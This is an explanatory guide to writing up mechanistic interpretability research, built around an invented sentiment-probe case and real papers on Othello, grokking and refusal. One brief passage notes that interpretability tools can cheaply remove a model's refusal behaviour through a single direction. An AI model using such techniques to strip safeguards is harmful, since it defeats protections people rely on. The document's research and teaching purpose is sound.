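# Writing up and presenting mechanistic interpretability findings

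## What is a mechanistic interpretability finding, and why is it hard to write up?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves. A person can learn almost nothing by reading through the weights, so researchers study the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network produces while it processes a particular text or image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, calls an analysis mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect.

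A finding in this field is a claim about a model's internals, together with the evidence for it. A write-up is any public account of a finding, whether a forum post, a web article, a preprint or a conference paper.

Most of the models studied are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list. Components called attention heads move information from one token to another. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, so researchers often speak of a "direction" in that space, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that can be strong, weak or absent in a given list.

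### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A *feature* is a pattern in a network's internal activity that researchers think represents something, such as a concept. One example in the survey is a direction that moves a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Features seldom correspond to single neurons, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that carry out a behaviour. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) identified a circuit of nine attention heads that the small model GPT-2 uses to complete a simple film review.

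The most common tool for finding a feature is the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on labeled examples to read a property off the activations, such as whether the current word is a noun or a verb. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In an October 2023 article in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, researchers used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

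Other tools change the model's activity and record what happens to the output. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zeros or an average. If a model stops closing its brackets when a certain head is ablated, that head probably has something to do with brackets. In *activation patching*, a researcher copies activity from one run of the model into another. Copying activity from "The capital of France is" into the right place in a run on "The capital of Italy is" may change the answer from Rome to Paris, which shows that the patched place matters for the answer. *Steering* means adding a direction to the model's activity while it runs. For example, adding the refusal direction can make a model decline a harmless request.

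### An invented investigation

Suppose a graduate student wants to know where a small language model stores the sentiment of a sentence, meaning whether it is favourable or unfavourable. (The case and all its numbers are invented.) While playing with the model, she types the start of a negative film review and notices that the continuations stay negative for a whole paragraph, long after the word "dreadful". She concludes that something in the model must be carrying the sentiment forward, and guesses that it is a single direction somewhere in the middle of the model's twelve layers.

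She collects 400 one-sentence film reviews, half of them favourable, and trains a probe at every layer on the activations at the last token. Accuracy on new reviews rises from 71% at the first layer to 92% at the sixth, then levels off. A labmate suggests repeating this on a copy of the model with random weights, which has learned nothing. The probe scores 66% on that copy, where guessing would give 50%.

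For the patching experiment, she pairs each favourable review with a matching unfavourable review of the same length and copies activations across, one layer and one token at a time. The heat map has a bright patch on the adjective in the early layers, as she expected, and an unexpected one on the full stop in layers five to eight. Ablating her direction at layer six lowers the model's accuracy at naming a review's sentiment from 90% to 68%, so a fair part of the ability survives. She then generates sixty continuations while steering with the direction, and saves the best five. Steering makes the continuations gloomy and, at higher strengths, turns them into gibberish.

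The SAE has no feature for sentiment, but it has about two dozen related features, including ones for praise of food, insults, and disappointment with sequels, and one that responds to both compliments and exclamation marks. One attention head appears to move the sentiment from the adjective to the full stop, but ablating it changes nothing. The probe fails on sarcastic reviews. She spends a week on a bug that had shifted every patch by one token. After three months she has some 140 plots, and her answer to the original question is that this one model represents sentiment largely in one direction, partly at the adjective and partly at the full stop, except when the text is sarcastic.

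Tigges and colleagues took a similar approach with real models. They derived a sentiment direction by five methods and got similar directions each time. On their own template sentences, swapping the value along the best of these directions reversed the model's prediction every time. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of phrases from real film reviews, the same swap worked in 53.5% of cases, against 0.6% for a random direction. Ablating the direction on the same dataset removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and ablating it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. The model had collected sentiment information at punctuation marks and names, which have no sentiment of their own. Even with this evidence, they could claim only that a single direction "mostly" captures the feature.

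### Where the difficulty lies

The student's situation is common. Neel Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), the best-known guide from inside the field, describes the typical project as "a mess of fun results, confusions, insights, and remaining mysteries". Researchers in every science face this problem, but interpretability adds its own difficulties.

Much of the evidence is qualitative. Reducing the heat map, the gloomy continuations or the two dozen SAE features to one number would lose what made them interesting. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), argue that this is normal in a young science. Biologists discovered cells by looking, and counting white blood cells became a tool of cancer research only much later. They add that a single summary number is good for deciding between a few known hypotheses, but interpretability researchers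 often do not yet know which hypotheses to consider. They report that when their own group changed how it trained dictionaries of features, the summary statistics looked promising until somebody inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

Olah and Jermyn also concede that qualitative work makes it very easy to fool oneself. Nanda adds that because the field needs such evidence, people neglect quantitative comparison with strong alternatives. Both points seem right. The student has to show the gloomy continuations because they explain what the direction does better than any percentage could, but a reader cannot tell from five of them how often steering works. Bau Lab's *Week 11*, the page on writing papers for David Bau's interpretability course, warns students about the criticism that the field is "just finding patterns".

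Interpretability methods can give misleading results, sometimes with no visible sign of trouble. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" to social emotion, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests it ran. In the paper's own demonstration, which is close to the student's case, 300 sentences from film reviews are fed to a BERT language model with random weights, and a simple probe for sentiment still does better than chance. The probe can do this because traces of the input words survive even in an untrained network. The student's 92% therefore means less than it appeared to, and a reader who does not know about the 66% will misjudge it.

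The opposite mistake is to conclude that an attention head does nothing because ablating it has no effect. Networks often contain redundant pathways, so when a researcher ablates one, another may compensate (the "hydra effect"). The head may still matter when the network runs normally. Because of hazards like these, Nanda wants authors to report technical choices they may think trivial, so that readers can check whether they misapplied a method, though this makes papers longer.

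The field also hasn't agreed on what would count as proof. Barez and colleagues find that researchers use even "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, and that they often validate methods by intuitive plausibility. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none passes on all three. Probing, for example, is rated "yes" for reproducibility but only "maybe" for falsifiability and predictability. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines that would have authors report their exact interventions, thresholds, datasets and code. Until such guidelines exist, the student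 has to argue for her standard of evidence as well as her result, often to a reviewer with a different standard.

The last difficulty is that the student will tend to forget how little her reader knows. By now she knows what "layer six, last token" refers to, why the full stop is surprising and which plots came before the bug fix, but her reader knows none of this. People overestimate how well others grasp what they mean, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. In an experiment by Keysar and Henly (2002), speakers read out ambiguous sentences and tried to convey one particular meaning. They thought they had succeeded in 72% of cases but had succeeded in only 61%, according to the forum post *Illusion of Transparency*.

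Lau, Geipel and colleagues found a much wider gap in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022). They sat 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back. One member of each pair spoke twelve ambiguous phrases, and the other chose the intended meaning of each from four options. Listeners chose correctly 44% of the time, but speakers believed the figure was 70% and listeners believed it was 85%. The researchers also played the recordings to Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers expected these listeners to be right half the time, but the Americans were right 35% of the time.

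Lau and colleagues say that their results apply directly to one-way communication such as letters and lectures. That may be a slight overstatement, since their phrases were ambiguous by design and a technical paper can define its terms. We shouldn't expect the same percentages for research papers, though the error probably runs in the same direction. The listeners' 85% matters as much as the speakers' 70%. Readers also overrate their own understanding, so a colleague who calls the student's draft clear has given her only weak evidence. Asking the listener to repeat the idea back, as Nanda suggests, is a better test.

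### What a poor explanation costs

Suppose the student publishes a muddled account anyway. Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, tried to say who pays. An explainer can put in a great deal of effort and spare the audience, or put in very little and leave the audience to struggle. If *a* is the effort of explaining, *b* the effort each person spends on understanding, and *N* the number of people, the total cost has the form

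*a* + *bN*

The writer spends *a* only once, but every reader spends *b*. Suppose twenty more hours on the student's write-up would save each reader ten minutes. With 120 readers, the time saved would equal the extra time she spent. With 600, her twenty hours would save a hundred. Olah and Carter give a more extreme example. Over 100,000 people read an average post on Olah's blog, so saving each of them one second saves nearly 28 hours in total, which they round up to 30.

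Olah and Carter state the formula for a research community in which everyone explains their own work and reads everyone else's. Each member's effort is then *a* + *bN*, which rises as the community grows. Past some size, people can no longer keep up, so they specialise and the field fragments. Olah and Carter call the accumulated shortfall in explanation *research debt*. Its opposite is *research distillation*, which means reworking ideas until they are easy to understand. This is unrelated to distillation in machine learning, where a small model is trained on a large one's outputs. They write that research distillation can take as much effort as the original discovery, because a good explanation often changes the idea itself.

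The arithmetic is hard to fault, but the argument assumes that all readers are alike. Bau Lab describes a pyramid in which many people glance at the title, fewer skim the abstract or look at the figures, and only a few read every word. Few interpretability papers can count on 100,000 readers of any sort. The formula also leaves out readers who give up after a page, having spent little time and learned nothing. And the student has to spend her own hours to save other people's. Olah and Carter think this is the main reason so little distillation happens, because researchers do not find it worth taking time from new results and those who would like to do it lack a career path. They are reporting their own experience and cite no survey.

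Some researchers have nonetheless written down how they think it should be done, but they form a small group. Nanda's guide is the last of four posts in the series *How I Think About My Research Process*. He bases it on supervising more than twenty papers and warns that it is a personal view. Olah and Carter wrote as editors of Distill, an online journal for clear explanation. The *Transformer Circuits Thread* publishes Anthropic's interpretability papers and short notes, including the one by Olah and Jermyn. Because Olah co-wrote two of these sources and Nanda co-wrote the sentiment study, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. Bau's course at Northeastern University (2026), in which student teams try to produce publishable interpretability papers, draws more on people outside this group. Its page on writing takes its formula for structuring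 a paper from the vision scientist Ted Adelson, and its advice on introductions from Jim Kajiya, a former papers chair of the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH.

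## How do you choose the headline result?

The student in the sentiment example has about 140 plots, but her readers will probably remember only a few sentences. The *headline claim* is the one statement that a reader should remember from a write-up. The *narrative* is the fuller version, a connected argument that presents one to three claims, their evidence and why they matter. Nanda argues in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that an author has to choose which details to give up, because readers will forget most of them anyway and may otherwise forget the ones that matter.

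### From a list of findings to a few claims

In Nanda's procedure, authors first list everything they have learned from the project. They go through the list carefully, preferably with someone else, and ask how comfortable they would be defending each item as backed by real evidence. Then they ask why other people might care and which items were hard to get.

Another person's view matters because the author is too familiar with the results to know which ones are surprising. Nanda suggests describing the project aloud to someone and asking what was most interesting, planning a talk about it, or having a language model summarise the notes. After each attempt, the author looks for what is missing, superfluous or misleading, and tries again. The author should end up with one to three claims, a short reason why each matters, and one to three key experiments for each.

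The student's list might look like this.

| What she learned | Could she defend it? |
|---|---|
| A probe reads sentiment with 92% accuracy from layer six | Partly. The probe on the untrained copy reaches 66% |
| Ablating the direction lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 68% | Yes, once she has a comparison |
| Patching at the full stop matters in layers five to eight | Yes, if the patching code is right |
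| Steering makes the continuations gloomy | Not yet. She saved the best five of sixty |
| The SAE has two dozen related features and none for sentiment itself | Yes, but she doesn't know what it means |
| One attention head seems to move sentiment to the full stop | No. Ablating it changes nothing |
| The probe fails on sarcastic reviews | Yes, but she hasn't asked why |

She shows the list to her labmate, who skips the 92% and wants to hear about the full stop. That suggests two claims. One is that a single direction at layer six carries much of the sentiment of a plain review. The other is that by the middle layers the model has moved part of this information to the full stop. The ablation supports the first claim, together with the probe and its untrained control, and the patching heat map supports the second. The steering, the SAE and the attention head go into an appendix. Sarcasm survives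 only in the word "plain". (How firmly she may word each claim is a separate question.)

Nanda then has the author ask whether the evidence in her summary could be true and the claim still false. This is possible for the student's first claim, because removing *any* direction at layer six might do damage, in which case the fall in accuracy would not be evidence about sentiment. She can check in an afternoon by ablating twenty random directions, one at a time. If each ablation lowers accuracy by only a point or two, the claim stands.

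### When to stop investigating

Nanda suggests that an author can start writing when she has learned something insightful that she could explain clearly to somebody else. *My Research Process* (2025), an earlier post in his series, describes the stage before writing as the time to find enough evidence to convince oneself of some key hypotheses. Neither standard requires her to tie up the loose ends, and Nanda remarks that projects rarely feel done.

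He admits that both tests are imprecise. He tells beginners to ask someone more experienced, or to pick a first project whose claim is obvious in advance, such as one method beating another on a given measure. The only firm number he gives is for people with a conference deadline, who he says should switch to writing a month before it.

In *How to win a best paper award* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has won several such awards, describes writing the conclusion before doing the research. He imagines that every experiment has come out as he hoped, and he drops the project if he could then say nothing beyond repeating the results. A researcher can use this test to check whether a result would matter, and Nanda's questions to check whether they have one.

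The student would have struggled with Carlini's exercise in her first week, when all she had was a model that stayed gloomy for a paragraph. After a month it would have been useful. Even if sentiment does sit in one direction at layer six of one small model, a reader can ask what follows from that. Bau Lab warns its students that reviewers will ask this about any paper that locates a concept inside a network.

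Nanda wants researchers to re-check the experiments their claims depend on before they write anything. He thinks many published papers are "basically false or wildly misleading". He recommends rebuilding the critical experiments by a different route where possible, and verifying everything worth mentioning in the paper, or at least three quarters of it.

This advice applies strongly to the student, because her bug had shifted every patch by one token. In a review that ends "the acting was dreadful.", the full stop is one token after the adjective, so an off-by-one error would produce exactly the bright spot that her second claim rests on. She believes she has fixed the bug, but some of the 140 plots are older than the fix. She should rewrite the patching code from scratch and also test the claim without patching, by ablating the direction at the full stop alone. Another reason Nanda recommends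 this sort of late experiment is that by the end of a project the author knows what a decisive test would look like, which she did not know when she ran most of the others.

### What counts as new

A paper also has to be new, and Nanda thinks the usual idea of novelty puts too much weight on shininess. He counts a result as new if it should change the probability readers assign to something they care about. By this test, a rigorous replication of a shaky result is new, and so is a failed replication of a popular paper or a negative result for a hypothesis that looked promising. A method that works in a standard setting, as everyone expected, is barely new. If it fails there, readers may still learn little, because they can't tell whether the method is bad or the researcher is inexperienced.

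Nanda concedes that many reviewers behave as though they disagree with him. Bill Freeman, a computer vision researcher at MIT, had often served as an area chair, one of the people who decide on papers after the reviewers have reported. In *How to write a good CVPR submission* (2014), he writes that chairs who must turn down at least 75% of submissions are "groping for reasons to reject a paper". Common reasons include results that are too similar to previous work and results that are too different from it to be believed. Freeman is recalling his own committees and gives no counts, but a replication would almost by definition be open to the first objection.

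Authors can say exactly which part of the work is theirs. Readers may find the same paper arrogant or modest depending on what its authors present as new, and Nanda cites his own work on the board game Othello as a case where this was tricky.

The earlier paper was *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, with no information about the board, until it could predict legal moves. They found that a non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, could read the state of the board from the model's activations, and that editing this internal board changed the moves the model predicted. Linear probes, which can only detect fixed directions, did badly.

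Nanda suspected that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. Li's team had labelled each square black, white or empty. But the model predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. A direction meaning "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black can't use it consistently. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. At one late layer these probes got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 74.8% for the linear colour probe and 98.7% for the non-linear one. Guessing the most likely colour for each square scored 61.8%.

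Nanda and colleagues claimed only the linear representation and a simpler way of editing the board, by adding a vector. The simpler edit left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, against 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. They credited Li's team in the second sentence of the abstract and spent a full paragraph of the introduction on what that team had shown, including the editing experiment. They used the earlier team's trained model, repeated its tests, and printed its probes in the same table as their own. They also wrote that their results "do not contradict" the earlier ones. Giving this credit may have been easier because Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers.

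The narrow claim was still worth a paper. Many interpretability tools assume that networks represent features as directions, and the Othello model had looked like an exception. The second paper gave readers who cared about that assumption more reason to believe it. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the core results took about twenty hours and the write-up took far longer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later repeated the exercise with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. They mostly added breadth, a kind of novelty that Nanda values and says reviewers tend not to.

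His other example is a paper showing that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. Researchers already knew that some concepts correspond to directions, and that fine-tuning could easily remove a model's refusals. The new findings were that refusal is one of these concepts, that its direction has much larger effects than earlier attempts had found, and that interpretability tools could remove refusals with little compute.

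This is bad news for the student, because Tigges and colleagues reported both of her claims in 2023. Her work replicates theirs in a different small model, so its value depends on how many readers doubted the original.

The probe's failure on sarcastic reviews, which she had reduced to the word "plain", is the finding most likely to change anyone's mind. To find out why it fails, she can ask the model to name the sentiment of those reviews. If the model also gets them wrong, it has missed the sarcasm, and the probe is accurately reading the model's mistake. If the model gets them right, at least some sentiment information lies outside the probe's direction. That result would work as the headline because it should make readers less confident that there is a single sentiment direction.

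### A worked example: the grokking paper

Nanda analyses one of his own papers to show how claims and evidence fit together. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a strange effect in small networks that OpenAI researchers had named *grokking*. A network first memorises its training examples and does very badly on new ones. After thousands more rounds of training with no visible progress, it abruptly learns to handle the new ones too.

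The task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

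**The first claim** is that the network solves the problem with trigonometry. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of *w* times the number, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine. To add two numbers it adds their angles, using the schoolbook identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and its counterpart for the sine. For every possible answer *c* it then computes the score

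cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which has its maximum, 1, when *c* is correct. With *a* = 100, *b* = 50 and *c* = 37, the bracket contains 113, the angle is a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1. The network gets the remainder for free because circles repeat. For any one value of *k* some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores for five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

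This is an odd thing for a network to do, and the authors could not expect anyone to believe it on the strength of one experiment. They offered four lines of evidence:

- The weights and activations are periodic. Of 56 possible frequencies, the part of the network that reads in the numbers makes real use of only six, and later parts use five of those.
- The matrix that turns the network's neurons into answers consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. What is left over comes to less than 0.55% of its size.
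- Of the 512 neurons, 433 follow a simple formula at a single frequency, which accounts for over 85% of the variation in each.
- Ablating any one of the five frequencies makes the network much worse. Ablating everything else makes it better, reducing its error measure (the loss) by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues call the periodic patterns "suggestive" and keep the ablations for last, as checks on correctness. This order makes sense because a pattern in the weights might be a by-product that the network never uses. Using different kinds of evidence also helps. Nanda judges whether two experiments differ by asking how well the result of one would have predicted the result of the other. After four periodic heat maps, a fifth would have added little, but the ablations could still easily have failed.

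**The second claim** is that the sudden jump reflects a gradual change inside the network. Once they knew the five frequencies, the authors could run the ablations on copies of the network saved earlier in training. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when the network can use everything except those frequencies. Removing them barely affects a network that has only memorised the pairs, so a rise in excluded loss means that the network has started to rely on the circuit.

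For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorises. From then until about epoch 9,400 the ordinary error curves are flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall. Performance then jumps between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the network discards what it had memorised.

Nanda says that this was "more like two papers" squeezed into the page limit of one. He justifies the merger by saying that the two claims fit a cohesive theme, but the paper itself contains a stronger justification. The second claim cannot stand alone, because both measures depend on knowing the five frequencies. Without the second claim, the first would have been a curiosity about how one tiny network adds. Grokking had puzzled many people with no interest in interpretability, which gave them a reason to read about the trigonometry.

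The work first had a different headline. Nanda published it as a forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), and wrote that his most important claim was that grokking has a deep relationship to "phase changes", sudden improvements that he saw in several toy tasks and suspected were everywhere in larger models. He marked much of the explanation as speculative. For the paper, Jacob Steinhardt suggested progress measures as the frame, and Lawrence Chan did much of the work on framing and writing. The new frame favoured the part of the work that the authors could best defend. Some of the speculation went into an appendix, which Nanda regretted, although he thought that peer review had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better. Nanda and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at ICLR 2023, a major machine learning conference, which listed it as a "top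 25% paper".

Readers did not necessarily take away the chosen headline result. In a later review of his own work, Nanda wrote that the paper's main impact was to prove that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network at all, and that people were too interested in the algorithm and in grokking. Progress has been slow on the wider promise that measures like these would help people understand sudden changes in other networks. Barez and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that grokking was still the most complete demonstration of progress measures. They also noted that researchers typically derive the measures from the finished network and apply them retrospectively. Nanda and his co-authors had acknowledged this limit, saying they could not predict when the jump would come. The findings about grokking itself have held up better. Later researchers explained it as a competition between a memorising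 circuit and a generalising one, and used that account to predict two new effects, which they then observed.

### The objection to looking for a story

An author who looks for a neat narrative will be tempted to leave out whatever doesn't fit it. Nanda calls this temptation one of the main traps in his own advice.

The student's condensed results already contain an example. She put the SAE result in an appendix because she did not know what it meant. But two dozen separate features, with none for sentiment as a whole, fit poorly with a claim about a single direction. She acted in good faith. The result looked unimportant because she was sorting by relevance to a claim she had already half chosen, so, unlike a dishonest author, she did not realize what she was leaving out.

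Nanda replies that the author must try to disprove the story before writing it. She should assume that she has made a mistake and that her argument has a hole, and look for both. She should also ask other researchers to look for problems, and run an experiment to test any they find. Nanda (2025) explains in *My Research Process* that many research insights are false by default, and that merely knowing this does not protect anyone. For the SAE result, the student could measure how closely each of the two dozen features lines up with her direction. If most of them point roughly the same way, they may be finer divisions of one broad feature. If they point in many different directions, her first claim is in doubt, and it is much better to learn this before she writes the paper.

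Nanda also thinks that trying to disprove your own result helps convince readers. When he reads a bold claim, he presumes it is false and looks for the flaw. If he finds a possible flaw that the authors never checked, he generally stops reading, but if they already checked it, he may find the paper exciting. As an author, Carlini similarly runs the experiment that answers a sceptical question before anyone can ask it.

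The Othello paper shows that reporting a contrary result need not weaken the headline. If the model works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves, the board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the moves often appeared first. They relaxed the test, first by requiring only 90% of the board and then only the squares that made each move legal, but the problem remained. They reported all of this and wrote that the board circuit "does not explain the entire model". They also showed that editing the model's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, and suggested that several circuits were at work.

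The grokking paper gives the objection a little more support. Its abstract describes the network as "fully" reverse-engineered, but 79 of the 512 neurons missed the 85% mark for the single-frequency formula, and Nanda's later review mentions details that the team never fully understood. The attack also doesn't always succeed. In subsequent work on how networks learn group operations, Nanda felt very confident of an algorithm that other researchers later replaced with a different one.

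An author's attempts to disprove her own story are only partly convincing, because she usually hopes it will survive and readers can't know how hard she tried. But a write-up with no narrative would not be safer. She would still have to choose which of 140 plots go on the first page, and without a stated claim she would have nothing definite to test.

### One idea, and how safe an idea

Carlini is stricter than Nanda about how many ideas a paper can have. He allows exactly one, and he writes it down well before he starts on the paper. An author with several ideas has to pick one, because a reader who is offered all of them will remember none. In his experience, trouble coming up with a title is a sign that the author is trying to do more than one thing in the paper.

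The grokking paper appears to break this rule, though perhaps only if its claims are counted strictly. Carlini allows several experiments and extensions that support the idea, and Nanda requires his one to three claims to share a theme. "Taking a network apart can reveal gradual progress behind a sudden change" is one idea that covers both halves of the paper. The student's original two claims fit the rule less well. Her claims about the direction and the full stop both concern sentiment in one model, but neither depends on the other. If the sarcasm result holds up, she should probably lead with it and use the direction as background.

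She would be taking a risk. Bau Lab teaches a distinction from Freeman's slides between two kinds of borderline paper. The "cockroach" is competent and dull, with decent reviews and a small improvement over earlier work, and nobody can find a reason to reject it. The "puppy with six toes" is fresh and delightful but has an obvious flaw. The flaw may not matter, but it gives a committee an easy reason to reject the paper. Freeman estimates that about a third of the papers in a chair's pile are obvious rejections and perhaps one is really good, so most of the pile is cockroaches and puppies. Bau Lab tells students that cockroaches often get in and many puppies don't.

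Carlini agrees that boring papers are more likely to be accepted, but advises against writing them. He starts perhaps five papers for each one he finishes, and when an idea works but doesn't matter much, he drops it or makes it a workshop paper or blog post. Most of his prize-winning papers were rejected at least once before being accepted, and one was rejected four times. Freeman thinks a mediocre paper does nothing for its author's career.

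Both men are successful researchers looking back, and we don't hear from people who followed the same advice and ended up with no papers. A student who needs a publication to finish her degree can't abandon four projects out of five. Nanda is more accommodating, acknowledging that a first or second paper at a top conference can really boost a career. He tells the people he supervises to do the best science they can for most of the project, then package it for the conference near the end.

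The student's replication of the sentiment direction is sound but unexciting, and its controls are in order. Her sarcasm result is more exciting, but she tested it on only one small model and however many sarcastic reviews happened to be among her 400. Bau Lab's advice for an exciting paper rejected over a flaw is to fix the flaw and resubmit. She can avoid a round of review by testing a few hundred sarcastic reviews and a second model before she submits. If the effect disappears, she still has the replication.

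## How should the paper be built around the headline?

Most readers of the student's paper will read only part of it, and few will read the parts in order. Shiely, Gallagher and Millar (2024) surveyed 139 researchers for *How, and why, science and health researchers read scientific (IMRAD) papers*. (IMRAD stands for introduction, methods, results and discussion.) They found that 98.6% read the abstract first, and 28% of that group said they stop there, always because the paper isn't relevant. Only 36% read the introduction next, and 21% leave it until last.

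Readers also look for figures. *Scim* (2022), a paper about software for skimming, describes an earlier study in which people sorting through documents scrolled quickly and noticed mainly the headings and the most visual content. In a survey reported in *Perceptions of scientific research literature and strategies for reading papers* (2017), researchers gave one piece of advice to a first-time reader, and the words they used most were "results", "figures" and "abstract". But more respondents rated figures and tables difficult than any other part of a paper, so a reader who jumps to a figure may not understand it. The survey used self-reports and drew its respondents largely through clinical trial networks, so the percentages may well be different in machine learning.

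### Where the writing time should go

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda concludes that an author should give about the same amount of time to each of the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, because the number of readers multiplied by each one's reading time is about equal for all four. In an invented example, 1,000 people read the abstract for one minute, 200 read the introduction for five, 250 study the figures for four, and 25 read the rest for forty, so each part gets 1,000 minutes of attention. A student with a month for writing would then give each part about a week.

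Nanda says he is only half joking. By the same logic, the title deserves a fifth of the time, though he admits he doesn't know how to spend it. The calculation also assumes that every reader's minute is equally valuable. Bau Lab considers the few who read every word the most important readers, because they include the reviewers.

There is a little evidence on the other side. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained models to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, then had an AI agent revise 30 borderline papers one section at a time without changing any numbers. Revising the results or discussion raised the predicted chance of acceptance by 5.4 to 6.1%, compared with 3.9 to 4.2% for the introduction and background. The gap is small, and the study measured predicted acceptance rather than real reviewers' decisions. The best model predicted 68% of ICLR decisions correctly,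 where guessing would give 50%. Konan et al. suggest that introductions had less room to improve because authors already polish them. Nanda's advice is probably best taken as a warning against writing the abstract an hour before the deadline. Authors who already polish their opening pages may gain more from working on their results section.

### From bullet points to prose

Suppose the student's extra tests came out well. She collected 300 sarcastic reviews, half of them complaints disguised as praise and half praise disguised as complaints. The model correctly identifies the intended sentiment in 81% of them. The probe gets only 30% right, because its output usually matches the literal sentiment. Ablating the direction barely affects the model's answers, and a second model gives similar results. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.) She can now start writing, with the sarcasm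 result as her headline.

Nanda would have her expand the paper in stages:

1. She writes the narrative as half a page of bullet points.
2. She outlines the introduction and then the whole paper, asking of each item what would go wrong if she cut it. The finding about the full stop fails this test and moves to an appendix.
3. She collects the key results and makes rough figures. If they don't support the claim, she still has time to run another experiment.
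4. She turns the outline into prose, with full technical detail.
5. She edits the draft repeatedly, cutting whatever doesn't serve the narrative.

The writer should ask for comments after every stage. Nanda finds it much faster and easier to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose. He suggests that authors without a supervisor swap drafts with someone else who is writing a paper.

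Two other machine learning researchers recommend much the same process. Jakob Foerster, in *How to ML Paper*, gives each planned paragraph one line in the outline, then keeps that line as a hidden comment above the finished paragraph so that colleagues can follow the argument. Sebastian Farquhar (2024), in *How to Write ML Papers*, works from sections to paragraphs to ideas to sentences, with a review at each level. Farquhar cites Foerster and thanks Nanda for comments, so the three did not reach this advice independently. None of them offers evidence that outlined papers turn out better, though rearranging an outline clearly takes less work than rearranging finished pages.

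An outline also guards against the common fault of drafting a section without stating its point. The forum post *Common research advice 2: say precisely what you want to say* describes junior researchers whose draft sections contain many paragraphs and five to ten figures but no discernible point. When asked what the point is, about half of them can state it clearly, even though they never wrote it down.

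The abstract belongs near the start of this process. Foerster recommends writing it before the results are final, because doing so exposes problems while the author can still fix the experiments. Gould, in *Guidelines for Writing Good Computer Science Papers in a Page*, advises writing it first and rewriting it last. Carlini often rewrites his abstracts four or five times.

### The abstract, sentence by sentence

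Nanda teaches how to write an abstract by annotating one of his own, from the 2024 refusal paper. He assumes the reader doesn't know what the paper is about and may guess wrongly. The student's abstract could follow his scheme like this.

| Sentence | Its purpose |
|---|---|
| Language models represent many concepts as directions in their internal activity, and earlier work has identified such a direction for sentiment. | Places the paper in its field with a statement that few readers will dispute |
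| Most of this work used plain sentences, so it is unclear whether models rely on the direction when a writer is being sarcastic. | Identifies the gap |
| We find that two small language models judge sarcastic film reviews almost without it. | Makes the headline claim |
| We locate the direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity, and then ablate it, which means removing it while the model runs. | Defines the two terms the evidence depends on |
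| In the first model, ablation lowers accuracy on plain reviews from 90% to 68% but on sarcastic ones only from 81% to 80%, and the second model behaves similarly. | Gives the main evidence, with numbers |
| The probe reads 70% of the sarcastic reviews literally, although the model usually names the intended sentiment. | Adds a different kind of evidence |
| This is preliminary evidence that a direction found on simple text can miss the same concept elsewhere, so researchers who use one to monitor a model should test it on indirect language too. | Explains why the result matters and how firm it is |

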